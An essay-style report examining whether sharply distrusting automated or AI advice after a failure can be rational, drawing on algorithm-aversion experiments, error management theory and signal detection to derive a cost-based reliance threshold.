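# Is it sensible to distrust automation sharply after it fails? Error management theory and the costs of misplaced trust

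## What is the reaction in dispute, and what would make it sensible?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human's judgement over that of a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Psychologists have mostly treated it as a bias, because someone who drops a forecasting model or an AI assistant after an error, and relies on something less accurate instead, gets worse results. But the reaction could be sensible if wrongly trusting a machine does more damage than wrongly doubting it. A habit of reacting strongly to failures might then do less harm over time than a milder response would.

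This defence could draw on two bodies of theory. According to error management theory, natural selection favours decision rules that are biased towards the less harmful of two errors. Researchers who study ecological rationality examine how well a simple rule fits the environment in which people use it. No published study appears to apply error management theory by name to automated advice, so anyone making the defence has to build it from work done for other purposes.

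### The experiments of 2015

The dispute goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried to explain why laypeople and experts still preferred human forecasts despite evidence that formulas were more accurate. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that formulas did better than people, and a later meta-analysis of 136 studies put their average advantage at 10%. They suspected that seeing algorithms make mistakes was part of the reason. A driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably think little of it. If she had changed routes because her GPS told her to, she might hesitate to use it again.

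In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. Their task was to predict real past applicants' percentile ranks among their classmates, using eight pieces of information about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made predictions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true answers. A third saw both sets side by side, and a control group had no practice. Everyone would then make ten more forecasts, but first they had to choose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own ten predictions or the model's. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth would earn $1.

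The other studies varied this design. One showed every participant both sets of forecasts and tried three payment schemes. Two were run online and had participants rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which the model had a much bigger lead. In the last, participants chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own judgement could not fully explain their choices. The model outperformed people in every study. People made 15 to 29% more error than the model on the admissions task and 90 to 97% more on the airline task.

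The largest study had 1,036 participants. A set of course notes, *Reproducing the original findings*, recomputes their choices from the original data:

| What participants had seen before choosing | Bet on the model |
|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts only | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts only | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In the pooled results, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. A companion page, *Replication report resources*, gives the gap as about 14 points and reports a similar one in a 2021 replication by Jung and Seiter.

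The participants who saw both forecasters had the best information and were among the least likely to choose the model. Across the five studies, 610 of these 741 participants saw the model beat the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who had seen the model win, the drop in willingness to choose it remained significant in three of the four studies where it could be tested. Seeing the human err did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human, although the human's mistakes were larger.

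The paper's subtitle includes the word "erroneously" because participants in every group of every study would have done better, on average, to choose the model. In the first study, the model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own earned $1.38. Dietvorst later made the complaint more general in an article from Chicago Booth, saying that people ask whether an algorithm will hit some performance target when they should ask whether it will do better than human judgement.

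The result is narrower than its reputation suggests. In the admissions task, the model missed by some 22 percentiles on average and landed within the paying range less than a fifth of the time. Participants therefore saw a mediocre forecaster miss repeatedly beside a somewhat worse one, and nobody in these studies watched a reliable machine fail once, as in the GPS story. The fall from 57% to 43% in the share choosing the model is a real shift, but "sharp distrust" would be a strong term for it. Even "aversion" may be too strong. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out, in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), that people can steadily prefer one thing without disliking the other, and that they may believe the algorithm in their own heads is better.

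In two studies with 1,199 participants, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) again found that people judge algorithmic mistakes more harshly than identical human ones (*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*). The broader evidence on trust in algorithms has become more mixed, however. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveyed economic experiments from 2020 onwards and concluded that people neither distrust nor defer to algorithms across the board.

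### Trust, reliance and two ways to go wrong

In this literature, "trust" can mean a judgement of a system's abilities, a willingness to depend on it, or the act of depending on it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) show in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that these do not always occur together. Some people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, while others call it untrustworthy but follow its advice. To avoid most of this confusion, this report defines trust as a person's belief about how likely a system is to be right, and reliance as acting on what the system produces.

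A traveller with a nut allergy uses an AI translation app to read a menu. Her trust in the app is her belief that it gets a dish right about 98 times in 100. She relies on the app if she orders a dish because the app describes it as free of nuts. She can trust the app without relying on it, by believing it is very probably right but still asking the waiter. The waiter is her fallback, meaning whatever she uses when she decides not to rely on the app.

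If she relies on the app and the dish contains nuts, that is misplaced trust, which means relying on the system in a case where it is wrong. If she refuses to go by the app and the dish was safe, that is misplaced distrust, which means refusing the system in a case where it is right. Both terms describe single cases and apply only in hindsight. Neither implies that she decided badly, since even a very careful user of a very good app will sometimes be unlucky. Researchers on AI advice often use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance instead, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice.

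The older names come from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Disuse can also cause disasters, and Parasuraman and Riley collected examples that happened because people ignored automated warnings.

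Costs were part of these concepts early on. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines disuse as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would maximise gains or minimise losses, and misuse as relying on it when ignoring it would do so. The report's measurements, however, leave costs out. In one experiment, participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs shown for three quarters of a second, with help from a detector that was right 60, 75 or 90% of the time. Misuse was the participants' error rate when the detector was wrong (27%), and disuse was their error rate when it was right (13%). The experimenters told everyone that reporting an absent soldier and missing a present one were equally serious, which is reasonable in an experiment but means that both kinds of error count the same.

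An earlier experiment by the same group had a result similar to the 2015 one. Participants judged 200 slides and saw the detector's verdict only after giving their own. They then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. As in the 2015 study, a correct answer earned the same reward whoever gave it.

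More recent work sometimes goes further and uses the name of the bias for a simple count of rejected advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public, codes the rejection of correct advice as "algorithm aversion", and reports a rate of about 45% in both groups. In this report's terms, that is a rate of misplaced distrust. Some of it may be bias, and some may be caution that happened to be unnecessary on that occasion.

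### Three standards for judging the reaction

Whether the reaction is sensible depends on the standard one applies, and at least three are in play.

One standard is accuracy of belief. Suppose the traveller catches the app turning "almond" into "apricot" and cuts her estimate of its accuracy from 98% to 60%, when the true figure is 97%. Her new estimate is further from the truth than her old one, so by this standard she has overreacted, regardless of how much harm an error could have done her.

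Another standard is expected loss in the present case, which depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Say her belief is still 98%, and she counts an allergic reaction as a hundred times as bad as missing a dish she could safely have eaten. If the app calls a hundred dishes safe and she eats them all, she can expect two reactions, a loss of 200. If she refuses them all, she can expect to miss 98 safe dishes, a loss of 98. She therefore does better to refuse, even though she correctly believes that the app is almost always right. When the same app translates a museum label, wrongly trusting it and wrongly rejecting it are about equally bad, so she should accept the translation.

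The remaining standard evaluates a rule rather than a single decision, by its total loss over all the systems and tasks a person is likely to meet. This matters because people seldom calculate expected losses. They rely on habits, and one might be to use a system until it first fails and then stop. A traveller who deletes any translation app after one dangerous mistake will discard some good apps. She may still lose less overall than if she kept them all, provided bad apps are common and an early failure is a fair sign of one, but she may lose much more if her only alternative is a phrasebook she cannot read.

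Dietvorst and colleagues based their 2015 verdict on accuracy, and they were right to call the reaction an error for the choice their participants faced, because the two possible mistakes cost the same. In the admissions task, a forecast that hit earned $1 and one that missed earned nothing. Participants therefore lost $1 if they followed the model when only their own forecast would have hit, or ignored it when only the model's would have. With equal losses, the forecaster that hits more often also has the lower expected loss, so comparing accuracy is enough to show which one to choose. The airline studies deducted 15 cents for each rank of error, whether the model or a person had made it. Another study used three payment schemes that differed in how they converted closeness into money, but none made a mistake by the model cost more than the same mistake by a person.

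Their data give weaker grounds for faulting what participants believed. In the first study, the control group guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 47% of the time. People who had watched the model guessed 28%. The true figure was about 18%, so seeing the errors brought trust closer to the truth. Those who had seen both forecasters gave the model 37% and themselves 32% on average, a five-point lead for the model when its real lead was four points. These are averages, and the researchers asked only after participants had chosen, so the figures cannot show what each person believed when they bet. Still, they give little sign that people distrusted the model too much. Much of the problem seems to be in how people acted on their beliefs, since most people across the five studies who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human.

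A defender of sharp distrust can grant nearly all of this, because the defence does not require the distrustful person's beliefs to be accurate. It rests on expected loss in settings where misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced distrust, and on the performance of a rule that people may have carried into the laboratory from such settings. The appeal to a rule needs caution, because almost any behaviour looks sensible in some imaginable environment. The defender has to specify the environment and show that people who follow the rule lose less there. Even then, a habit that helps where misplaced trust is the more harmful error will lose people money where it is not, as it did for the participants who bet on themselves.

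If misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced distrust, can a person who distrusts a machine sharply after it fails lose less overall than one who keeps an accurate count of its errors? In which uses of AI is misplaced trust more harmful, and in which is misplaced distrust more harmful?

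## How does error management theory turn unequal costs into a bias?

The arithmetic behind the defence comes from an older theory, signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook. An observer must decide whether ambiguous evidence comes from a real signal or from background noise. She can report a signal that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm) or overlook one that is (a false negative, or miss). As long as signals and noise sometimes look alike, she cannot rule out both mistakes. If she requires less evidence before reporting a signal, she will miss fewer signals but raise more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common signals are and how much each mistake harms her.

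### From smoke detectors to courtship

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse used this reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as coughing, vomiting and panic, so often go off needlessly. He called it the smoke detector principle, because most people tolerate a smoke detector that responds to burnt toast when one that ignored faint smoke might also ignore a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that a lion might have made. Running away uses 100 calories, and staying put when there is a lion causes a loss equivalent to 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is better to run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. When the chance is exactly 1%, 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary, and the proportion is lower for noises that sound more like a lion.

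In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse works through a case in which harmful and harmless cues are equally common but overlap in strength. A false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 10. Nesse's threshold triggers a response to 98.6% of the harmful cues and 57.9% of the harmless ones. A threshold halfway between the two kinds of cue would classify about 84% of each correctly. Over 100 cues, the halfway threshold produces about 16 errors and Nesse's produces about 30. But about eight of the 16 errors are misses, so together the 16 cost about 87 units, while Nesse's 30 cost about 36, less than half as much.

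*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) extended the argument from bodily defences to judgements about other people. If one error was repeatedly more costly than the other over evolutionary history, selection can favour a rule that avoids the costlier error, even if that rule is wrong more often. Their test case was courtship, where a man who wrongly inferred that a woman was interested in him wasted some time, whereas one who overlooked real interest lost a chance to reproduce. The theory therefore predicts that men overestimate women's sexual interest, except their sisters'. It also predicts that women underestimate men's commitment, because being abandoned with a child was worse than a longer courtship.

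In Haselton and Buss's first study, 217 undergraduates rated statements about men, including one that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments. On a seven-point scale where higher scores meant more avoidance of commitment, women gave men an average of 4.52 and men gave other men 3.96. A second study with 289 participants found the commitment bias again. The difference was in the predicted direction, but comparing women's opinions with men's cannot show which group is mistaken. Haselton and Buss also inferred the costs of each error by reasoning about ancestral life, since nobody could measure them.

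That weakness matters for the defence of distrust. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) suggests that most if not all psychological biases fit the theory, since two errors will almost never have exactly the same cost. A theory that broad explains little until someone specifies the costs in advance. The theory can also be used to explain trust. The closest example in research on AI is *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge the senders of messages that AI may have written. It suggests that readers may give senders the benefit of the doubt because falsely accusing someone has a higher social cost than being fooled.

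### The evidence threshold

Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), took a formula from Green and Swets to show how costs set the threshold. Let *s* be a state of the world, such as a snake in the grass, let ¬*s* be its absence, and let *e* be the evidence. A person should adopt the belief that *s* is the case when

p(e|s) / p(e|¬s) > [p(¬s) / p(s)] × [(vTN − vFP) / (vTP − vFN)]

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a snake than if there is not. On the right, p(s) and p(¬s) are the chances of a snake and of no snake before anyone looks. The four *v* terms are the effects of each outcome on survival and reproduction:

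- vTP is the value of a true positive, believing in a snake that is there.
- vTN is the value of a true negative, dismissing a snake that is not there.
- vFP is the value of a false positive, believing in a snake that is not there.
- vFN is the value of a false negative, dismissing a snake that is there.

The last bracket is therefore the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss, each compared with getting the same case right. Haselton and Nettle count acting as if something were true as a form of belief, so the formula doesn't settle whether the bias is in what people think or only in what they do. *The subtleties of error management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) develops this distinction.

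In the paper's example, an animal sees something long and thin that could be a snake or a stick. There are nine sticks for every snake, so the first bracket equals 9. Moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy. If correct outcomes are worth zero, the threshold is 9 divided by the cost of missing a snake. When that cost is also 1, the animal should move only if the evidence is more than nine times as probable with a snake as with a stick. The threshold falls to 1 when the cost is 9, and to 0.18 when it is 50. At 0.18, the animal should move even if the evidence is five times as probable with a stick as with a snake.

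The paper gives a threshold of 0.82 for a miss cost of 10, where this calculation gives 0.9. Haselton and Nettle measure both errors relative to correct outcomes, which sets correct outcomes at zero, so 0.9 is the consistent figure. A threshold of 0.82, or 9/11, requires a miss to be 11 units worse than a correct detection, for instance because detecting a real snake has a benefit of one unit. Nesse's 2005 paper also has an 11 in this place, although the costs in its own table imply a 9, because they include the cost of fleeing even when the danger is real. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the general argument, but it shows that a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the values assigned to correct outcomes.

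Haselton and Nettle call any threshold below 1 a bias towards seeing snakes. By that definition, the bias appears only when a miss costs more than 9. But because sticks are so common, an animal trying to be right as often as possible would require nine-to-one evidence of a snake. An animal facing a miss cost of 2 already needs only half as much evidence. It is simpler to combine the evidence with the base rate and ask how probable a snake is. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, the animal should move when the odds of a snake are better than one to ten, a probability above 1/11, however common snakes are.

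### The threshold for relying on a machine

The same reasoning works for someone deciding whether to rely on an automated system. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong in the present case. Let C_T be the loss from misplaced trust and C_D the loss from misplaced distrust, each measured against what the other choice would have brought in the same case. If she relies on the system, she loses C_T when it is wrong, so her expected loss is p × C_T. If she refuses it, she loses C_D when it is right, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × C_D. Refusing is better when

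p × C_T > (1 − p) × C_D

Adding p × C_D to both sides gives p × (C_T + C_D) > C_D, and therefore

p > C_D / (C_T + C_D)

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold, the probability of error above which refusing costs less than relying. Dividing top and bottom by C_D gives 1/(1 + C_T/C_D), so the threshold depends only on the cost ratio C_T/C_D. For the traveller with the nut allergy, the ratio was 100. Her threshold is 1/101, just under 1%, so she is right to refuse an app she expects to be wrong 2% of the time. For the museum label, the ratio is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

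Nesse's lion rule uses the same formula. Running uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so staying put beside a real lion is 9,900 calories worse than running. The threshold is then 100/(9,900 + 100), or 1%.

The fallback affects both costs. If the waiter knows no more about the dish than the app does, the traveller gains little by refusing the app when it is wrong, so C_T shrinks. If he also turns her away from safe dishes, C_D grows. Both changes raise the threshold and make relying on the app more attractive. Someone who compares a machine's error rate with zero, or looks only at how bad a failure would be, ignores the fallback. The formula covers only two options, so it leaves out checking the output before acting on it.

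### Nineteen successes and one failure

Suppose someone starts with no idea how reliable a system is and treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Under it, her estimate of the error rate after any run of cases is the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. After 19 successes, the estimate is 1/21, or 4.8%. The system then fails, and it rises to 2/22, or 9.1%. What she should do depends on the cost ratio:

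| Cost ratio | Reliance threshold | After 19 successes (4.8%) | After the failure (9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rely | Rely |
| 5 | 16.7% | Rely | Rely |
| 15 | 6.25% | Rely | Refuse |
| 30 | 3.2% | Refuse | Refuse |

At a cost ratio of 15, the threshold is 1/16. One failure ends her reliance, and she needs 11 further successes to restore it. Ten would bring her estimate down to 2/32, which equals the threshold, and the eleventh would take it below. At a ratio of 1, the failure should not change her behaviour.

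After one mistake, the person in the third row lowers her trust in the system only from 95% to about 91%, which is what the evidence warrants given where she started. Her reliance changes abruptly because this small drop takes her estimate below the threshold for using the system. To an onlooker, she might seem to have overreacted, since she now refuses a system she still thinks is right most of the time.

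This supports the defence only within a narrow range of cost ratios. If the ratio is below 10, she should keep relying on the system after the failure, and if it is above 20, she should not have been relying on it even after 19 successes. More generally, after *n* successes in a row, one failure reverses the decision only if the cost ratio lies between (n + 1)/2 and n + 1. This is because the first failure roughly doubles her estimate of the chance of failure, which changes her decision only if she was within a factor of two of her threshold. A defender therefore has to show that the cost ratio is about the right size for the system's record, not just that misplaced trust is the worse error.

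The example also assumes that she knew nothing about the system beforehand. Suppose she had started with a test report showing ten errors in 1,000 similar cases and had given it full weight. The failure after 19 successes would then raise her estimate of the error rate from about 0.98% to 1.08%, and at a cost ratio of 15 she should keep relying on the system. A sharp reaction therefore makes more sense when a system has a short record than when it has a long and relevant one.

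Another difficulty is that someone who stops relying on a system may never see the 11 further successes. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, studied a version of the snake problem in which a walker does not know how often there is a snake in the grass. Each day he can cross and find out, or take a long detour and learn nothing. De Lara proved that a walker who maximises his expected payoff over time switches at most once, from crossing to avoiding, and only just after a bad outcome. He never crosses again because he gets no new evidence to change his mind. Someone who stops relying on a system and also stops looking at its output is in the same position. To collect the 11 successes, she has to watch the system without depending on it, as the traveller could by reading the app's translation and then asking the waiter. She would have needed to do the same at the start, because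 under a uniform prior her first estimate is 50%, and at a cost ratio of 15 she should see 15 successes before relying on the system at all.

De Lara's model also gives a reason to be slower to quit. The walker learns something from each crossing that he can use on later days, so crossing can be worthwhile even when the odds that day are slightly against it. The reliance threshold is based only on the present case. A person who expects to use a system many more times might therefore do better to continue after the first failure, even though her estimate of 9.1% exceeds her threshold of 6.25%.

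### The mismatch objection

Unlike the argument about machines so far, error management theory depends on evolution. Seixas and Al-Shawaf (2023), in *Error Management Theory and the Evolution of Cognitive Bias*, list three conditions for a bias to evolve: the situation must be uncertain, the two errors must differ in cost, and both of these must recur over evolutionary time. Decisions about automated advice can meet the first two conditions but not the third, because automation is far too recent to have shaped how people evolved.

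Psychologists call this kind of problem evolutionary mismatch. *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis* describes how mechanisms that evolved in one environment can produce harmful behaviour in another where the inputs have changed. In Nesse's medical example, a failing heart cannot move enough blood, and the kidneys respond to the change in pressure by retaining fluid, which makes the condition worse. Dehydration was the usual cause of low pressure in earlier environments, and retaining fluid was the right response to it. Johnson and colleagues accept that the costs and probabilities of errors have probably changed a lot, and that evolved biases may not work well today.

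The objection doesn't affect the reliance threshold. Johnson and colleagues distinguish error management as a general engineering principle, which applies to smoke alarms as well as people, from the claim that natural selection built it into human minds. Anyone can use the engineering principle to work out when not to rely on a machine. The objection is to the further claim that such costs produced people's actual reaction to machine failures. A defender of that claim can answer that people inherited a general caution about hazards, which machine failures now trigger, or that they learned the rule from costs they face today.

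### An inherited caution about hazards

Food aversion is a promising model for inherited caution. Haselton and Nettle note that one bout of sickness after eating a food can produce a strong, lasting avoidance of it. The animal may miss out on a safe food for the rest of its life, but that is less harmful than eating a deadly poison. This closely resembles a rule of using something until it first fails. Vampire bats, which have no food other than fresh blood from live animals, do not form such aversions.

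Food aversion also shows how specific these mechanisms can be, since tastes and smells trigger it but sights and sounds generally do not. In other experiments that Haselton and Nettle review, people overestimated how often electric shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of damaged electrical outlets, although an outlet is a far more likely source of a shock. Haselton and Nettle conclude that the mind probably has many specialised biases rather than one general one. If inherited caution does not extend to a broken outlet, it is hard to see why it would extend to a bad forecast. The defender would have to identify something in a machine's failure that triggers an older response.

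Wariness of other people might explain why people distrust automation sharply after it fails. Haselton and Nettle argue that people tend to treat one selfish or aggressive act as a sign of lasting character, because keeping a harmful partner usually did more damage than losing a good one. Perhaps an AI system that converses like a person sets off the same response. If so, people should react at least as harshly when a human errs. In the 2015 experiments, however, the model's mistakes put people off it, while the human's had no significant effect. These results do not support the idea, but they do not refute it either, because the mistakes were honest forecasting errors rather than betrayals.

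Haselton and Nettle expect biases with relatively fixed content, such as food aversions and fear of snakes, to vary less between cultures than biases that depend more on the environment. If sharp distrust of machines were an inherited bias of this kind, it should take much the same form in different societies and be hard to unlearn.

Even if researchers found all this, it would explain the reaction without justifying it. Nesse notes that many people with snake phobias live in cities where they almost never see a snake. Their fear may have a good evolutionary explanation, but it still burdens them and protects them from very little. To justify distrust of a particular machine, the defender would have to show that the costs of wrongly trusting or distrusting it resemble the costs that shaped the caution.

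### A rule learned from present costs

Alternatively, people may learn how cautious to be. Nesse argues that many defences adjust with experience. An animal that repeatedly meets a cue without coming to harm reacts to it less, and one that has survived several attacks reacts more readily. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a person who may look carefully before crossing a road even when few cars are about, because she has learned how harmful a mistake would be and not because she has an inborn fear of cars. People can therefore learn sensible caution even about things that are new in evolutionary terms. De Lara's walker needs no inherited bias either, because his payoffs and what he has seen lead him to give up after a bad outcome.

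This answer avoids the mismatch objection, but the evolutionary part of the theory then explains little. Selection may have given people the ability to learn from losses, but whether a particular rule is justified depends on present-day losses, weighed with arithmetic that signal detection theory had already supplied. That makes the claim easier to test. If people have learned their distrust from losses, it should be stronger where misplaced trust does more damage and weaker where the two errors are equally harmful. Where refusing a good system is the worse mistake, people should tolerate more failures before giving it up.

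The defender would also have to show that people get the feedback they need to learn such a rule. The traveller finds out quickly if she eats a dish that the app wrongly called safe, but she may never find out that a dish she refused was safe. De Lara's result shows that even an ideal learner can quit when the true risk was low enough to keep going, and then never correct his overestimate of the danger. Nesse describes something worse in panic disorder, where people respond to a false alarm as if it were a real danger and then become more prone to further attacks. A learned rule can therefore end up more cautious than even the present costs warrant.

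The 2015 results are also hard for this account to explain, because the two mistakes cost the same in that study. If participants were following a habit learned where one mistake was worse than the other, the habit should fade when people make repeated choices in which both mistakes cost the same and see after each choice what they would have earned by following the model.

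## Do unequal costs justify lower trust, or only more cautious use?

Someone who stops using a machine after it fails may now think it is wrong more often than she had thought, or she may have barely changed her estimate but decided that the machine isn't good enough for the task. Haselton and Nettle's formula does not separate these two explanations. McKay and Efferson (2010) argue in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that the theory has to separate them, because unequal costs can easily justify cautious behaviour but seldom justify an inaccurate belief.

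### Biased behaviour and biased belief

By their definitions, behaviour is biased if a person makes one kind of error more often than the other over many cases. A belief is biased if it departs systematically from what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same evidence. Such a reasoner revises probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require.

The behaviour of the traveller with the nut allergy could be biased even if her beliefs were not. She did better to reject her translation app's advice even when she correctly believed that it was right 98% of the time. If she refuses 100 dishes that the app calls safe, about 98 of those refusals are errors, and all of these errors are cases of misplaced distrust. Her belief about the app is still accurate, so an onlooker would be wrong to infer from her refusals that she underrates it.

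McKay and Efferson make the same point with the example of George Clooney in a bar. If he will approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested, and he knows that 2% are, he will approach every woman and be rejected 98% of the time, even though he judges his chances accurately.

It can be hard to guess from how often someone uses a system whether she errs more by trusting it or by distrusting it. A user who accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 99% of the time looks trusting. But if she picks the 100 she rejects more or less at random, she rejects about 99 correct outputs and accepts about nine wrong ones, so she wrongly distrusts the system eleven times as often as she wrongly trusts it.

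### The charge that the theory adds nothing

If error management theory is only about behaviour, it holds that people should make the less serious error more often to avoid the more serious one. McKay and Efferson agree, but they point out that this already follows from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. On that theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. The reliance threshold comes from this calculation. The seriousness of each error affects how she acts on her estimate of the error rate, but the estimate should depend only on evidence.

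Their model also shows that a modest cost ratio can change behaviour a lot. As the ratio rises from 1 to 3, the reliance threshold falls from 50% to 25%. Raising the ratio from 3 to 20 lowers the threshold by only another 20 percentage points. A modest difference in costs could therefore account for a good deal of refusal without any distortion of belief.

Defenders of sharp distrust can accept this objection if they only want to justify refusing to use the machine, since expected utility theory justifies that equally well. The objection matters more if they want to justify rating the machine as less reliable than its record warrants.

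### When an inaccurate belief could pay

McKay and Efferson do find one new claim in the theory, that a biased belief can be adaptive because of the behaviour it produces. They say this holds only if some constraint prevents people from having accurate beliefs, an assumption Haselton and Nettle left out. Take someone who hears an object approaching. She is better off being ready too early than too late, but her best policy is to estimate the arrival time accurately and then get ready early. A bias towards early estimates is better only if her estimates are bound to be wrong.

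A person may also be unable to adjust her threshold to the stakes. Suppose she always refuses a system when she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. At a cost ratio of 15, she will act correctly only if she believes the odds of an error are 15 times what they really are. In the earlier example, one failure after 19 successes raised a reasonable estimate of the error rate from 4.8% to 9.1%, which crossed the correct threshold of 6.25%. To switch from using the system to refusing it at the same point, she would have to think it wrong 43% of the time before the failure and 60% after. Both estimates would be far too high, but they would lead her to the right decisions as long as the cost ratio stayed at 15.

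If she can adjust her threshold after all, she risks counting the loss from a failure twice, once in her belief and once in her threshold. Say a system is wrong 1% of the time and she multiplies the odds of error by 15, so that she puts the error rate at about 13%. If she also applies the cautious threshold of 6.25%, she refuses a system she ought to use. Over 100 cases she loses 99 units, whereas relying on the system would have lost her 15.

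McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night to give its owner extra time. They note that the trick would stop working once the owner caught on. It would also be a nuisance to anyone who already allowed an extra ten minutes.

### The defence of biased belief

Johnson and colleagues defend the stronger claim. They accept that people who could estimate costs and probabilities accurately could manage their errors through "cautious-action policies", without false beliefs. But they think people often cannot keep track of how likely and how costly each error is, and may not even notice some of their errors. They also think that combining this information is hard and leads to further mistakes.

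They add that natural selection works under constraints. A biased belief might have required fewer biological resources than a cautious policy, or been quicker to act on, or easier to build from existing mental mechanisms. Biased beliefs might also have persisted because every evolutionary path to a better arrangement passed through worse ones. In support, they cite a model of overconfidence in which biased actors need much less information to decide as well as fully informed, rational actors who add a margin for risk.

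This shows that a biased belief could be a good substitute for a calculation, but not that people have such a belief about machines. Johnson and colleagues also cite evidence that people are poor at Bayesian reasoning, but poor reasoning can produce errors in either direction, and their argument holds only if people tend to make the less harmful mistake.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) are more cautious. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, they agree that biased beliefs can be optimal but find recent explanations of overconfidence and self-deception lacking in crucial respects. They ask for an account of the mechanisms that determine behaviour and of how the constraints those mechanisms impose evolved. By that standard, a list of possible constraints is only a start. They also warn that evidence will be hard to collect, because only the person who holds a biased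 belief experiences it. Anneli Jefferson goes further on unrealistic optimism, arguing that error management theory fits the existing data badly and that some evidence contradicts it.

McKay and Dennett apply a strict test to each false belief they survey, asking whether an accurate belief combined with a sensible policy would have done the same job. They allow that selection may not always have had that simpler solution available. Only positive illusions, which are overly favourable views of oneself and one's prospects, pass the test. Distrust of machines does not obviously fit that description, though overrating one's own judgement does, and it could lead someone to reject a machine's advice without thinking any less of the machine.

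A false belief might also supply motivation that a policy can't. Haselton and Buss (2009), in *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs*, suggest that a man who overestimates a woman's interest may find the courage to approach her, when an accurate estimate would have left him too anxious.

### Are users of AI constrained in this way?

The best evidence that people can adjust their thresholds comes from an experiment unrelated to AI, reported in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020). In it, 670 people in Zurich took part in a game about guessing whether a hidden state was red or blue. A die roll set the state, with blue twice as likely as red. Each guesser received a private hint that was right 60% of the time, and some could also see earlier guesses. In some sessions, a wrong guess earned 6 francs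 less than a right one, whatever the state. In others, it earned 12 francs less when the state was red.

With equal costs, someone guessing alone should always say blue, because the chance of red is only 43% even after a red hint. If the cost of missing red doubles, they should say red whenever its chance is above one third. That means saying red after every red hint, or about 47% of the time, even though blue is still more likely. The actual share of red guesses rose from 16.9% to 58.8%. People guessed red somewhat too often in both conditions, but the shift was about the right size. Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger an evolved bias by describing the red payoffs as rewards and punishments from an unseen "we". This had no detectable effect, though they acknowledge that the wording may have failed to trigger the bias.

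People can respond sensibly to unequal costs when somebody tells them the costs and the probabilities. AI users often know neither. A person who asks an assistant for a summary may never learn whether it was right, and may have little idea what a mistake would lead to. A driver whose car misreads a lane marking has no time to weigh costs and probabilities. Such users plausibly rely instead on a rough impression of how good the system is.

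But a rough impression could be about right rather than too pessimistic, and a user who has only that can still adopt a simple rule about when to act on it. A pharmacist who uses an AI system to read handwritten prescriptions can decide to phone the doctor every time without persuading herself that the system reads them badly. Her employer can put the decision in writing so that nobody has to work it out again. The constraints on natural selection that Johnson and colleagues list matter little here, because a person can adopt a better rule in an afternoon.

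The argument that lower trust motivates people to keep checking is harder to dismiss. Checking a system that is nearly always right is dull, and people may stop if they know how rarely it makes a difference. An exaggerated sense of danger might keep them checking, much as overconfidence keeps the suitor approaching. This extends Haselton and Buss's suggestion, and it would justify underestimating the system's reliability only where a written rule or a compulsory check could not achieve the same result.

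### What a lowered belief does elsewhere

The threshold for relying on a system depends on the task, but people tend to carry their estimate of its reliability from one task to the next. After the "apricot" mistake, the traveller put her app's accuracy at 60% when it was really 97%. The lower estimate didn't help her with menus, because an accurate one would already have led her to ask the waiter.

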